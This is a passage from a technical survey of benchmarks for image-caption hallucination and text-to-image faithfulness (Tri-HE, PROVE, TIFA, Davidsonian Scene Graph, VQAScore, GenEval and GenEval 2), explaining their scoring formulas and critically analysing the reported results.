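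The other judge is GPT-4, which gets the claim, the graph's triples and a list of the objects, but not the image. Its instructions tell it to accept a claim that follows from several triples together or from common associations, and to allow broader inference if the claim contains a word like "might". When GPT-4 rejects a claim, it also says whether the error is in an object or the relation.

For an answer with n triples, of which h are hallucinated, the error rate is h / n. Wu and colleagues average it in two ways:

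Hallu_Q = 100% × (sum of h / n over all questions) / (number of questions)

Hallu_I = (sum of Hallu_Q over all images, each computed on that image's questions) / (number of images)

Hallu_Q weights every answer equally, regardless of length, and Hallu_I weights every image equally, regardless of how many questions it has. This keeps a few long answers from dominating a model's average.

Wu and colleagues formally define an object hallucination as a triple with an object that the graph lacks, and a relation hallucination as a triple with two objects from the graph but a relation that appears nowhere in it. If all three parts appear in the graph but not in that combination, they call the triple a prediction error, not a hallucination. This means, oddly, that a false (woman, riding, bicycle) counts as a prediction error if a man elsewhere in the picture is riding a horse. GPT-4's instructions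 don't include this category, so it would presumably count the triple as a relation hallucination.

The table gives Hallu_I, in percent, for some of the models. Wu and colleagues tested the newer models only with a different judge, the open language model Llama 3.3.

| Model | Object errors, GPT-4 judge | Relation errors, GPT-4 judge | Object errors, Llama 3.3 judge | Relation errors, Llama 3.3 judge |
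|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.3 | 25.3 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.6 | 22.0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 22.3 | 17.9 | 23.3 | 13.5 |
| InternLM-X2 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 19.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | – | – | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| InternVL2.5 | – | – | 17.2 | 12.2 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, five of the seven models made more relation errors than object errors, and Wu and colleagues concluded that relation hallucination is the more serious problem. But in their later results, with Llama 3.3 as the judge, all four models made more object errors. InternLM-X2 was scored by both judges, and its relation errors fell from 20.6% under GPT-4 to 12.5% under Llama 3.3, while its object errors barely changed. Which type of error is more common seems to depend on how lenient the judge is about relations, so it is safer to compare models under the same judge.

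Human raters also scored the answers for 20 images on a five-point scale. GPT-4's triple-by-triple verdicts correlated with these ratings at 0.43 to 0.81, depending on which model wrote the answers, while the NLI judge's verdicts correlated at only 0.23 to 0.43. For answers by GPT-4V, the strongest model tested, the correlation was 0.73 with GPT-4 as the judge, 0.55 with Llama 3.3 and 0.42 with the NLI judge. For all seven models, GPT-4 agreed better with people when it judged triples than when it judged whole sentences. This is further evidence that splitting a text into small claims helps, though 20 images is a small sample.

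Models made fewer relation errors on the object pairs they mentioned most often. For the most frequent fifth of pairs, LLaVA-1.5's relation error rate fell from 22.0% to 18.4%. One would expect this if models, like scene graph generators, partly guess a relation from the two objects.

### PROVE: questions with programs attached

Tri-HE relies on people to check each question. Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues automated most of that work in *Trust but Verify* (ICCV 2025). Their benchmark, PROVE, starts from 5,000 photographs from the DOCCI dataset, with human-written captions averaging 136 words. A language model had already turned each caption into a scene graph with an average of 41 tuples.

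GPT-4o receives the caption and the graph and writes 10 to 15 questions with answers. For each pair, it also writes a short Python program that looks up the answer in the graph. For example, one question is about the colour of the planes on the concrete. Its program searches the graph's entities for "planes" and returns their colour, "blue and white". A pair is kept only if the program runs and its output means the same as the written answer.

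The program test removed 28.1% of the pairs, 18.3% because the program failed and 9.8% because it returned a different answer. Further filters removed about half of the rest. They screened out questions answerable without the image (such as what is written on a stop sign), incomplete answers, awkward wording, near-duplicates, and answers that a separate model found unsupported by the image. About 10,600 pairs remained.

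The programs protect against answers that GPT-4o made up, but they can't detect a mistake in the caption, because the graph comes from the caption. To check for such problems, three annotators reviewed each of 170 question-answer pairs produced in the same way. By majority vote, they judged 98.2% of the answers correct and 95.9% of the questions relevant.

The programs are not used to score a model's answer. A language model extracts tuples from the answer, and separate code calculates two scores. Let g(X) be the set of tuples in a text X. Q is the question, A the correct answer, B the model's answer, C the caption and I the image.

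helpfulness = share of tuples t in g(A) − g(Q) for which max sim(t, b) > θ, over all b in g(B)

truthfulness = share of tuples b in g(B) for which max( max sim(b, c), p(I ⊨ b) ) > θ, with the inner maximum over all c in g(C)

Helpfulness is recall, the share of the correct answer that the model gave, leaving out what the question already stated. Truthfulness is precision, the share of the model's claims that either the caption or the image supports. The function sim measures the similarity of two tuples using a sentence-embedding model, and the threshold θ is 0.75. The term p(I ⊨ b) is an estimate, from the object detector Grounding DINO, of how likely the image is to support claim b.

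Similarity is a poor test for numbers. In one published example, GPT-4o said a wall with five stripes had four, and scored 78.4 for helpfulness and 72.8 for truthfulness. In another, it read a pocket watch showing 8:30 as 10:10, and scored 73.7 and 75.3. These look like average similarities from before the 0.75 threshold is applied, but they are close enough to it that a wrong number could easily pass. Under SPICE's stricter rule, "four" and "five" don't match.

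Prabhu and colleagues describe their main finding as a trade-off between helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o was the most helpful of the 12 models, scoring 57.9 against 50.5 for LLaVA-1.5 7B, a much smaller and older model. LLaVA-1.5 7B was the most truthful, scoring 87.3 against 85.7 for GPT-4o. But across all 12 models, the correlation between the two scores was about 0.1, so they look nearly unrelated. Without the least helpful model, Qwen2-VL 2B, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.25, which is still too weak to establish a trade-off from 11 models.

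The results do support the weaker claim that gains in helpfulness haven't brought gains in truthfulness. In the InternVL2 family, helpfulness rose with model size, from 52.2 to 53.9 to 54.6, while truthfulness rose from 83.7 to 84.6 and then fell to 82.2.

Prabhu and colleagues also asked people to rate the answers of four models. PROVE's scores had a correlation with these ratings of 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.57 for truthfulness. The best correlations from three language-model judges were clearly lower, at 0.58 and 0.32. PROVE's truthfulness score still leaves much of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

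### True claims that the reference lacks

Measuring precision against a reference treats any detail missing from the reference as false. Prabhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of four puppies. A model correctly says that there are "four labradoodle puppies", but a language-model judge given only a short caption scores the answer 1 out of 5 because the caption doesn't mention the breed.

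This also happens in published benchmarks. The supplement to *Trust but Verify* shows a case where the judge's only information about the image was "tennis racket, ball". The model wrote that the ball was resting on the racket's strings. The judge called this a hallucination because it wasn't in the list, and again gave 1 out of 5.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of a model's claims that are true, and let r and f now be the shares of its true and false claims that the check accepts. The measured precision is then

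m = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Suppose one model's claims are true 95% of the time, but it mentions fine details, so the check recognises only 80% of its true claims (r = 80%). A second model's claims are true 90% of the time, but it sticks to obvious things, so the check recognises 95% of its true claims (r = 95%). If the check also accepts 10% of each model's false claims (f = 10%), measured precision is 76.5% for the first model and 86.5% for the second. The first model scores ten points lower even though its claims are false half as often.

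The simplest remedy is to make the reference more complete. CHAIR combines object labels with reference captions because using either alone gave higher hallucination rates that were partly erroneous. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o list further objects in each image, had people check the list, and counted a mentioned object as correct if it was in either the caption or the list. They added attributes similarly. Qwen2-VL-7B's overall CAPTURE score was 58.0 on images with long reference captions and 46.5 on images with shorter ones, while its object precision against the extended lists was 83.7% and 81.1%, respectively. These results aren't directly comparable, because the two sets contain different images and CAPTURE measures more than object precision. However, Zhang and colleagues attribute CAPTURE's lower precision on the second set to details missing from the shorter captions.

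The same omissions matter more when the comparison is used to train a model. Zhang and colleagues trained models to revise their own captions, with a penalty for adding objects and attributes that the reference lacks. They acknowledge that this sometimes penalizes a true addition, but report that such cases were uncommon and did little harm. Their annotators could leave out up to 20% of the objects in each image. The penalty doesn't cover relations, because matching them was too unreliable.

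CompreCap avoids the problem by scoring how much of the annotated graph a caption covers. Mentioning a true object that isn't in the graph doesn't lower the score, but neither does mentioning an invented one, so the score isn't much use for detecting hallucinated objects.

Wu and colleagues knew that GQA's graphs were incomplete, so they kept only images with at least five annotated relations. GPT-4V then wrote triples explaining the correct answers, and people checked these before they were added, bringing the average graph to 19 triples. The additions cover the reasoning behind GPT-4V's answers, so the graph may still lack the detail another model used to reach the same answer.

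In one example, a model described people at a train station as "walking around" the area. Wu and colleagues classed this as a relation hallucination because the image doesn't directly show it. But GPT-4 judged the claim without seeing the image, so the verdict would probably have been the same if the people had been walking and no annotator had recorded it.

The agreement with human raters doesn't show how often this happens, because a correlation measures whether the judge and the raters put answers in a similar order. If the judge wrongly rejected an extra 15% of the triples in every answer, the correlation would stay exactly the same. The hallucination rates of 39% to 54% that Wu and colleagues found with the GPT-4 judge are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model is wrong. The judge's leniency also leads it to accept some wrong answers. Its instructions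 treat "man" and "woman" as the same kind of object, for example, so it may accept an answer that confuses them.

PROVE is the only one of these systems that checks the image when the reference graph doesn't support a claim, and Prabhu and colleagues measured the effect of this check. Without it, the truthfulness score averaged 15% below human ratings and had a correlation of 0.39 with them. With it, the correlation rose to 0.57, but the score was 11% too high, mostly because the detector, Grounding DINO, accepted false claims. Replacing Grounding DINO with OFA, a model for judging whether an image supports a text, lowered the correlation to 0.45.

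In the formula, the image check raises both r and f. The two errors have opposite effects on the average, so a check could have no bias and still be wrong about many individual claims. A detector is also better suited to confirming objects than relations.

This uncertainty also affects the supposed trade-off. GPT-4o's truthfulness was 1.0 point below LLaVA-1.5 7B's on specific questions and 2.6 points below on requests for a description. Prabhu and colleagues attribute the larger gap to more hallucination in open-ended answers. But longer descriptions also contain more true details that the caption lacks and the detector can't confirm, and the published averages don't separate these details from hallucinations.

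## Davidsonian Scene Graph: checking generated images question by question

To check an image generator, Davidsonian Scene Graph builds the graph from the prompt and checks the image against it. A visual question answering (VQA) model answers a short question about each item in the graph, so nobody has to annotate the image or run a scene graph generator on it. The check covers only what the prompt mentions, so an image can get a perfect score even if it contains objects the prompt didn't ask for.

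### TIFA

In *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built such a check from three models. The language model GPT-3 picks out the elements of the prompt and writes two questions for each, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is the element itself. For "a wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", the questions about "wet" are "is the dog wet?" and "is the dog wet or dry?". A second language model then answers each question from the prompt alone, and a program discards the questions where the two models' answers differ. People reviewed 1,000 of the remaining question-answer pairs and found only seven unreasonable.

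Finally, a VQA model answers the questions from the image. The score is the share of answers that match:

TIFA = (questions answered as expected) / (all questions)

The usual alternative at the time was CLIPScore, which turns the prompt and the image into one vector each and measures how similar the vectors are. Hu and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 5 for 800 images. TIFA's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.60, and CLIPScore's was 0.33. They think this is because a single vector loses detail that separate questions can pick up. They also had people answer about a thousand of the questions, and the VQA model's answers matched theirs 84.5% of the time. Its errors caused fewer than a quarter of the failed questions, and the rest were due to real faults in the images.

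The rating instructions probably increased TIFA's agreement with human ratings. Annotators were told to judge an image by how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, and TIFA's score also counts elements.

### What DSG changed

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, identified three faults in the questions that TIFA and similar systems generate. Some questions are compound, so a "no" to "is there a blue motorcycle?" could mean either that the motorcycle is missing or that it has the wrong colour. Some are duplicates, such as "is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?", which count one item twice. Others are invalid because they concern a property of something that isn't in the picture, and VQA models often answer "yes" to these. Given an image made from the prompt "a car playing soccer", one VQA model answered that there was no car, and then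 that the car was playing soccer.

The Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) avoids these faults by building the questions in three steps. A language model carries out each step, using instructions and more than 20 worked examples written for that step.

1. It extracts tuples from the prompt. They are like SPICE's, except that some hold a "global" feature of the whole picture, such as bright lighting.
2. It turns each tuple into a yes/no question.
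3. It lists the parents of each tuple, which are the tuples that must be true for the question to make sense.

If the VQA model answers "no" to a parent question, all of that question's children also count as "no", whatever the model answers to them. For example, "Is the motorcycle blue?" can count as "yes" only if the model answers "yes" to "Is there a motorcycle?" The score is the share of questions that count as "yes".

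The name refers to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in the 1960s that a sentence like "she rode through the park at night" combines several simple claims about one event: it was a ride, she was the rider, it went through the park, and it happened at night. DSG also splits a sentence into the smallest claims that can be true or false, but its tuples describe things and pairs of things rather than events.

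Suppose the prompt is "a woman in a red coat riding a blue bicycle", and the generator draws her on a blue scooter instead:

| No. | Tuple | Question | Parents | VQA answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman | Is there a woman? | – | yes | yes |
| 2 | coat | Is there a coat? | – | yes | yes |
| 3 | bicycle | Is there a bicycle? | – | no | no |
| 4 | coat, red | Is the coat red? | 2 | yes | yes |
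| 5 | bicycle, blue | Is the bicycle blue? | 3 | yes | no |
| 6 | woman, wearing, coat | Is the woman wearing the coat? | 1, 2 | yes | yes |
| 7 | woman, riding, bicycle | Is the woman riding the bicycle? | 1, 3 | yes | no |

The raw answers give 6/7, or 0.86, and the dependency rule lowers the score to 4/7, or 0.57. Dropping questions 5 and 7 instead gives 4/5, or 0.80. The penalty for a missing object is a matter of convention. *HalLoc* uses the opposite convention to the dependency rule for invented objects, counting each as a single error.

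Cho and colleagues compared all three ways of counting using PaLI, their best-performing VQA model. The correlation with people's overall ratings was nearly the same for each (0.57 with the rule, 0.56 with dropping, 0.57 with neither). Agreement with people on individual questions rose from 65.2% without dependencies to 73.8% with the rule, though part of this gain may be built in, because annotators were told to mark such questions as invalid. The rule therefore matters mainly to someone who reads the separate answers rather than only the total.

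Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FIHA*, applied the same rule to multimodal models that answer questions about existing images. Their program fills in question templates with objects, attributes and relations from an image or its caption. If a model is wrong about whether an object exists, every other question about that object counts as wrong, even those it answered correctly. This lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B by 2.7%, GPT-4V by 6.0% and mPLUG-Owl, a weaker model, by 29.6%. Yan and colleagues conclude that weak models fail mostly at recognising objects. But the size of the drop also depends on how many questions the templates produce for each object.

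### Good questions, uneven answers

DSG's questions are better than TIFA's. Experts who reviewed the questions for 30 prompts judged 96.5% of DSG's to be about a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's, and 97.5% to be free of duplication, compared with 65.4%. DSG's questions also covered every tuple that people had written for the same prompts, and all the dependencies were valid. Thirty prompts is a small sample, but DSG also led when GPT-3.5 checked for duplicates on all 160 prompts in the set, with 90.5% of its questions free of duplication, compared with 73.4% of TIFA's.

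DSG's better questions didn't always bring its scores closer to human judgments. With PaLI as the VQA model, the correlation with people's ratings from 1 to 5 was 0.57 for DSG and 0.43 for TIFA. With InstructBLIP instead, TIFA was slightly ahead, at 0.46 to 0.44.

These correlations also depend a lot on who does the rating. With the VQA model mPLUG, TIFA's correlation was 0.60 with Hu and colleagues' ratings but only 0.35 with those Cho and colleagues collected. The prompts and the five image generators were the same, so the difference seems to come mostly from the raters.

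Cho and colleagues then had people answer the questions for DSG-1k, a set of 1,060 prompts from ten sources, and compared their answers with those of the VQA models. PaLI matched people on 83.6% of questions about colour, 82.6% about whole objects and 78.3% about spatial relations. It matched them on 70.3% of questions about actions, 67.4% about counts, 59.1% about materials and 21.1% about style. Some of these disagreements are weak evidence against PaLI, since people also disagreed among themselves about whether a picture was "highly detailed".

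Lettering is different, because there is a right answer. PaLI almost always answered "yes" if the picture contained any text. On images from a variant of Google's Imagen generator, it accepted 70.6% of the requested lettering, while people accepted 1.8%. The false-detection rate f must then be about 0.7, so a "yes" from PaLI is very weak evidence, multiplying the odds that the text is right by 1.4 at most.

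PaLI still ranked the three generators in the same order as people did. It scored them 80.5, 83.9 and 83.4, while people scored them 59.1, 66.2 and 63.1. So in 2023 the method could rank generators, but its scores were far too high, and its individual answers to some kinds of question were unreliable.

### One question or many

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, argued against splitting the prompt. Their VQAScore is the probability that a VQA model assigns to "Yes" when asked a single question containing the whole prompt: "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no."

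Their best argument concerns prompts with two similar things in them. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", DSG asked "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". If the picture shows an angry person on the phone and a happy person sitting, both answers can be "yes", although the picture is wrong. The prompt requires one person who is both on the phone and happy, but nothing ensures that separate questions refer to the same person.

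Winoground tests this. Each item has two images and two captions that differ only in word order, and a method passes only if it picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Lin and colleagues ran all the methods on the same VQA models, including CLIP-FlanT5, which they trained. The table shows the percentage of items passed. Random guessing passes 16.7%, and people pass 85.5%.

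| VQA model | TIFA | DSG | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 14.5 | 14.0 | 28.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 29.8 |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 46.0 |

VQAScore also agreed with human ratings better than DSG did on all five sets tested, though often by a smaller margin. With LLaVA-1.5, for example, it scored 82.2 to DSG's 78.8 on one set and 66.4 to 54.3 on another.

But the methods in this comparison also differ in how they use the VQA model's output. DSG and TIFA use its final answers, while VQAScore uses a probability. Final answers produce many ties between captions, which may be why DSG did worse than chance at picking the right one. LLaVA-1.5 also answered "yes" to 80% of the DSG questions whose correct answer was "no", but a probability can still separate a confident "yes" from a doubtful one.

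*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate the two effects by running DSG, VQAScore and Soft-TIFA on the same recent model, Qwen3.5-27B. Soft-TIFA splits the prompt but averages the probabilities of "yes". The first three columns give rank correlations with human ratings, and the last gives the percentage of Winoground items passed.

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF | Winoground |
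|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG (split, final answers) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 44.5 |
| Soft-TIFA (split, probabilities) | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 64.8 |
| VQAScore (whole, probability) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 75.5 |
| DEPICT (both) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 74.5 |

On Winoground, Soft-TIFA closes about two thirds of the gap between DSG and VQAScore while still splitting the prompt. Its questions also differ from DSG's, so its use of probabilities may not explain the whole improvement. Splitting the prompt matches human ratings better on TIFA160, whose raters were told to count elements, while asking a single question does better on GenAI-Bench, whose creators, Lin and colleagues, also developed VQAScore.

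GenAI-Bench includes prompts with negation, and these expose a flaw in how DSG and Soft-TIFA score answers. Both treat "yes" as the right answer to every question. For "a street with no cars", a question like "are there cars?" then penalises a correct picture. Ramos and colleagues fix this by having the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone, and scoring how well the answers agree:

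a = p_t × p_v + n_t × n_v

Here p_v and n_v are the probabilities of "yes" and "no" given the image, and p_t and n_t are the same probabilities given the prompt. If the probability of "no" is 0.95 in both cases, Soft-TIFA scores the empty street 0.05 and the new rule scores it about 0.91. On a test of negated captions, the new rule raised accuracy from 19.1% to 88.3%.

The new rule also raised the split method's correlation on GenAI-Bench from 0.55 to 0.67, closing most of the gap to VQAScore. So most of the single question's advantage there came from how the split methods scored answers, not from splitting itself. On Winoground the new rule added only one point, and the remaining gap of about ten points is probably because splitting loses information about which entity is which. Other results favour splitting. Roy and colleagues found that it helped a small model greatly on Winoground, and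 a December 2025 comparison for the benchmark GenEval 2 also favoured it.

DEPICT averages the split score and the whole-prompt score. It has the highest correlation with human ratings on all three sets, but its lead over the best single method is clear only on GenAI-Bench. On the other two, the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

All of this takes human ratings as the standard. Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) object in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* that such ratings mix in personal preference. If the prompt asks for a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, people can reasonably disagree about whether it is worse to leave out the fruit or to make the shirt blue, but a picture with both faults is worse than one with either. Their benchmark, T2IScoreScore, uses only comparisons of this second kind. It has 165 prompts, each with 4 to 76 images arranged in a graph where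 every step away from the correct images adds an error.

They tested ordering and separation along each path through the graph. Ordering is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the number of errors. Separation is how far apart the scores of neighbouring groups of images are, measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The "real errors" columns cover the images that were hardest for TIFA and DSG, which contain mistakes that generators made on their own.

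| Method | Ordering, all | Ordering, real errors | Separation, all | Separation, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 73.7 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 | 76.6 |

Saxon and colleagues conclude that TIFA and DSG don't significantly outperform CLIPScore, even though both need about a million times as much computation when run with GPT-4V. DSG ranked the real errors less accurately than CLIPScore did in five of the seven VQA set-ups the researchers tried.

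The separation result is weaker evidence than it looks. The statistic ignores direction, so a method can do well by keeping two groups apart even if it scores the worse images higher. It also favours methods that rarely produce ties, because any difference in score between two groups of one image each counts as perfect separation. The groups average about 3.4 images, and CLIPScore almost never produces ties, while scores based on the share of seven yes/no answers often do. Saxon and colleagues point out that the ordering test has the opposite bias, because it penalises CLIPScore for small differences between equally faulty images. Both biases make DSG's advantage over CLIPScore hard to measure, but on the real errors it was small at best.

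That finding may not hold for newer VQA models. In Ramos and colleagues' comparison, DSG running on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small 2025 model, correlated with human ratings at 0.44, 0.61 and 0.49 on the three sets, while CLIPScore correlated at 0.17, 0.30 and 0.06. Saxon and colleagues would object to the ratings, and nobody seems to have rerun their error graphs on current models.

Sometimes the split and whole-prompt methods fail together. *JoLT* (2026) presents a method for generating high-resolution images that adds plausible details beyond the prompt. Human raters judged that its images matched the prompt better than those of two of its three rivals, but VQAScore and two versions of DSG all ranked it last. *JoLT* attributes this to checking elements one by one, but VQAScore scores the whole prompt at once, so splitting can't fully explain the result.

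The best argument for splitting a prompt into questions is that the answers show what went wrong. A VQAScore of 0.4 for the woman on the scooter doesn't show that the bicycle is the problem, but DSG's third question does. This makes the method useful for training as well as testing. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), a language model writes an average of 18.2 such questions per prompt, and the share answered "yes" serves as a reward for the image generator. If a parent question fails, its children count as "no" without being put to the judge. Such training also rewards the generator for exploiting the judge's mistakes. With a judge like PaLI, for instance, the generator could earn the reward for lettering by drawing any text at all.

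## GenEval and its successors: a check that drifted, and evidence drawn on the image

DSG relies on a VQA model's "yes" or "no", which doesn't show what the model based its answer on. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) instead uses an object detector to find the objects in a generated image, and a program then uses their bounding boxes to determine whether the image matches the prompt.

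GenEval has 553 prompts built from templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]". They cover six tasks: one object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a position (left of, right of, above or below), and two objects with different colours. The objects come from the 80 kinds labelled in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, because the detector was trained on it.

The detector gives each object a box, an outline and a confidence, and the program keeps objects with a confidence above 0.3. For counting it requires 0.9, because the detector tends to report extra boxes when an image contains several objects of the same kind. To name a colour, the program crops the image to the object's box and paints everything outside the outline grey. CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, then picks the closest of ten colour names. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt,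 and the program reports which part failed.

Position depends on the centres of the boxes. Let y be the height of a box's centre, measured downwards from the top of the image, and h the height of the box. Object B counts as below object A if

y_B > y_A + 0.1 × (h_A + h_B)

The last term is a margin. Ghosh and colleagues added it because people don't see two merged objects as above or below each other. A value of 0.1 agreed best with human answers.

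*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that GenEval would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the boxes overlap so much. A table's box runs from the tabletop to the floor. Suppose it is 400 pixels high, and a suitcase 300 pixels high stands on the floor under it, level with the table's feet. The suitcase's centre is 50 pixels lower than the table's, but the required margin is 70, so the picture fails. In this arrangement, any suitcase more than two thirds as tall as the table fails. The same suitcase could pass if it stood on the floor in front of the table, where its box would be lower in the image, even though it would no longer be under the table.

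Such cases were uncommon enough that GenEval agreed well with human judgments when it came out. Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with people 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them in 91% of cases. CLIPScore's agreement with people was 80% overall but only 68% on position, where GenEval's was 82%. A third of the images came from a web search rather than a generator, which may have suited a detector trained on photographs.

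### The audit

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight image generators released between 2022 and 2025. They also ran six of them on rewritten prompts, which add detail to the originals. Three annotators judged each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations. The table shows the results for the original prompts, in percent. The calculation for the last column is explained below.

| Generator | Passed by people | Passed by GenEval | Gap | Gap expected from a constant 17% error rate |
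|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 14.7 |

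Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The generators change while the judge stays the same, and its scores move away from human judgment. They attribute the drift to new images that no longer resemble the detector's training data. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised a table like this from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but found no dining table in Bagel's image of one. Toothbrushes in COCO are mostly in bathrooms or hands, and things in the sky are often birds. When Bagel was given the prompt "toothbrush above a bus", it put the toothbrush in the right place, but the detector labelled it a bird.

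These examples are convincing, but the growing gap isn't good evidence that the detector makes more mistakes on newer images. Suppose GenEval always misjudges a share e of images, whether they are correct or not. If people pass a share p of a generator's images, GenEval wrongly fails e × p of them and wrongly passes e × (1 − p), so

gap = e × p − e × (1 − p) = e × (2p − 1)

The two kinds of error roughly cancel out for a weak generator, but a strong one produces few bad images that could pass by mistake, so nearly all the errors lower its score. The 83% agreement in 2023 implies an error rate of 17%, and the last column of the table shows the gaps this rate would produce. Those gaps average 12.4 points for the last four generators in the table, compared with 11.9 in the audit. Most of the trend could therefore have occurred even if the detector was exactly as reliable as before. Even Gemini's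 gap of 17.7 points is compatible with about 82% agreement on individual images, though the audit doesn't report per-image agreement.

The images do seem to matter when comparing generators of similar quality. With rewritten prompts, people passed 95.3% of Flux's images and 94.8% of Qwen-Image's, but GenEval's scores were too low by 15.7 points for Flux and 7.6 for Qwen-Image. A constant error rate can't explain that difference, or why GenEval ranked Gemini below both Qwen-Image and Bagel on the original prompts when people ranked it first.

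Human scores also vary between studies. Ghosh and colleagues' annotators gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 57% on a sample of the prompts, compared with 42.5% in the audit. GenEval gave the model 50% in that first study, so by those annotators' scores, GenEval was already seven points too strict in 2023.

Whatever the cause, GenEval can no longer separate the best generators. Papers often report gains of two or three points, much less than GenEval's error. With rewritten prompts, people passed at least 94.8% of the images from each of the last four generators in the table, so there is also little left to improve.

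Training can push GenEval scores in the other direction. *GDRO* (2026) found that when generators were trained with the GenEval score as a reward, a separate scoring model rated their images as less coherent and worse in style than the original generator's. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports GenEval results "only for completeness", partly because fine-tuning on one popular dataset raises GenEval scores without improving other benchmarks. In its comparison, a small open model trained on the GenEval reward scored 0.90, ahead of OpenAI's GPT Image 1 at 0.84. On a test of drawing long texts, the small model scored 0.11 and GPT Image 1 scored 0.96.

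### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2, the replacement that Kamath and colleagues built, has 800 prompts made from templates. Its vocabulary has 40 objects (half of them from outside COCO), 18 attributes, 9 relations and counts from two to seven. Each object, attribute, relation or count in a prompt is an atom, so "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. There are 100 prompts for each length from 3 to 10 atoms.

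Annotators checked each atom separately for half of the prompts. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, getting 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Much of that gap arises because one wrong atom fails the whole prompt, but long prompts are also harder than that alone would predict. Gemini got 84.4% of atoms right on the original prompts. If its errors were independent, it would have got about 60% of three-atom prompts and 18% of ten-atom prompts entirely right, but it got 58% and 4%.

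The automatic score for GenEval 2 is Soft-TIFA. A template turns each atom into a question with an expected answer, so no language model has to write the questions and no atom goes unchecked. The VQA model Qwen3-VL-8B then looks at the image, and p_i is the probability it gives to the expected answer for atom i. For a prompt with N atoms there are two scores:

AM = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N

GM = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(1/N)

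AM, the arithmetic mean, estimates the share of atoms that are right. GM, the geometric mean, is meant to reflect whether the whole prompt is right, because one very low probability pulls it down sharply. For an image that Flux.1-dev made from the bicycle prompt, the probabilities were:

| Question | Expected answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| How many bicycles are in the image? | four | 0.00000008 |
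| What color are the bicycles? | white | 0.99 |
| Are there any bicycles in the image? | yes | 0.99 |
| Are the bicycles in front of the cows? | yes | 0.99 |
| How many cows are in the image? | three | 0.00000005 |
| Are the cows plastic? | yes | 0.99 |
| Are there any cows in the image? | yes | 0.99 |

AM is 0.71, the same as the share of correct atoms (5 of 7). GM is 0.01, so the image as a whole fails.

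GM is harder to interpret when the VQA model is less certain. If one of the seven probabilities were 0.01 and the rest 0.99, GM would be 0.51. If the low one were 0.00000008, as for the bicycles, GM would be 0.10, even though both images have one wrong atom. This may partly explain why GM scores are higher than the human scores for whole prompts, for example 44.6 against 31.0 for Gemini. AM is closer to the human scores for atoms, at 82.8 against 84.4.

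High GM scores therefore need some caution. In *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), a planning model that can generate or edit an image up to five times per prompt reached a GM of 84.3 across all 800 prompts. This is a large improvement on the 2025 generators, but it doesn't mean that 84.3% of the images were right, and the paper notes that GM isn't the share of constraints passed. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) adds a useful safeguard by also reporting scores from a different VQA model that answers the same questions.

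To compare Soft-TIFA with other methods, Kamath and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. An image counted as correct if annotators approved all its atoms.

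| VQA model | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA (AM) | Soft-TIFA (GM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 89.8 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.0 | 88.1 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
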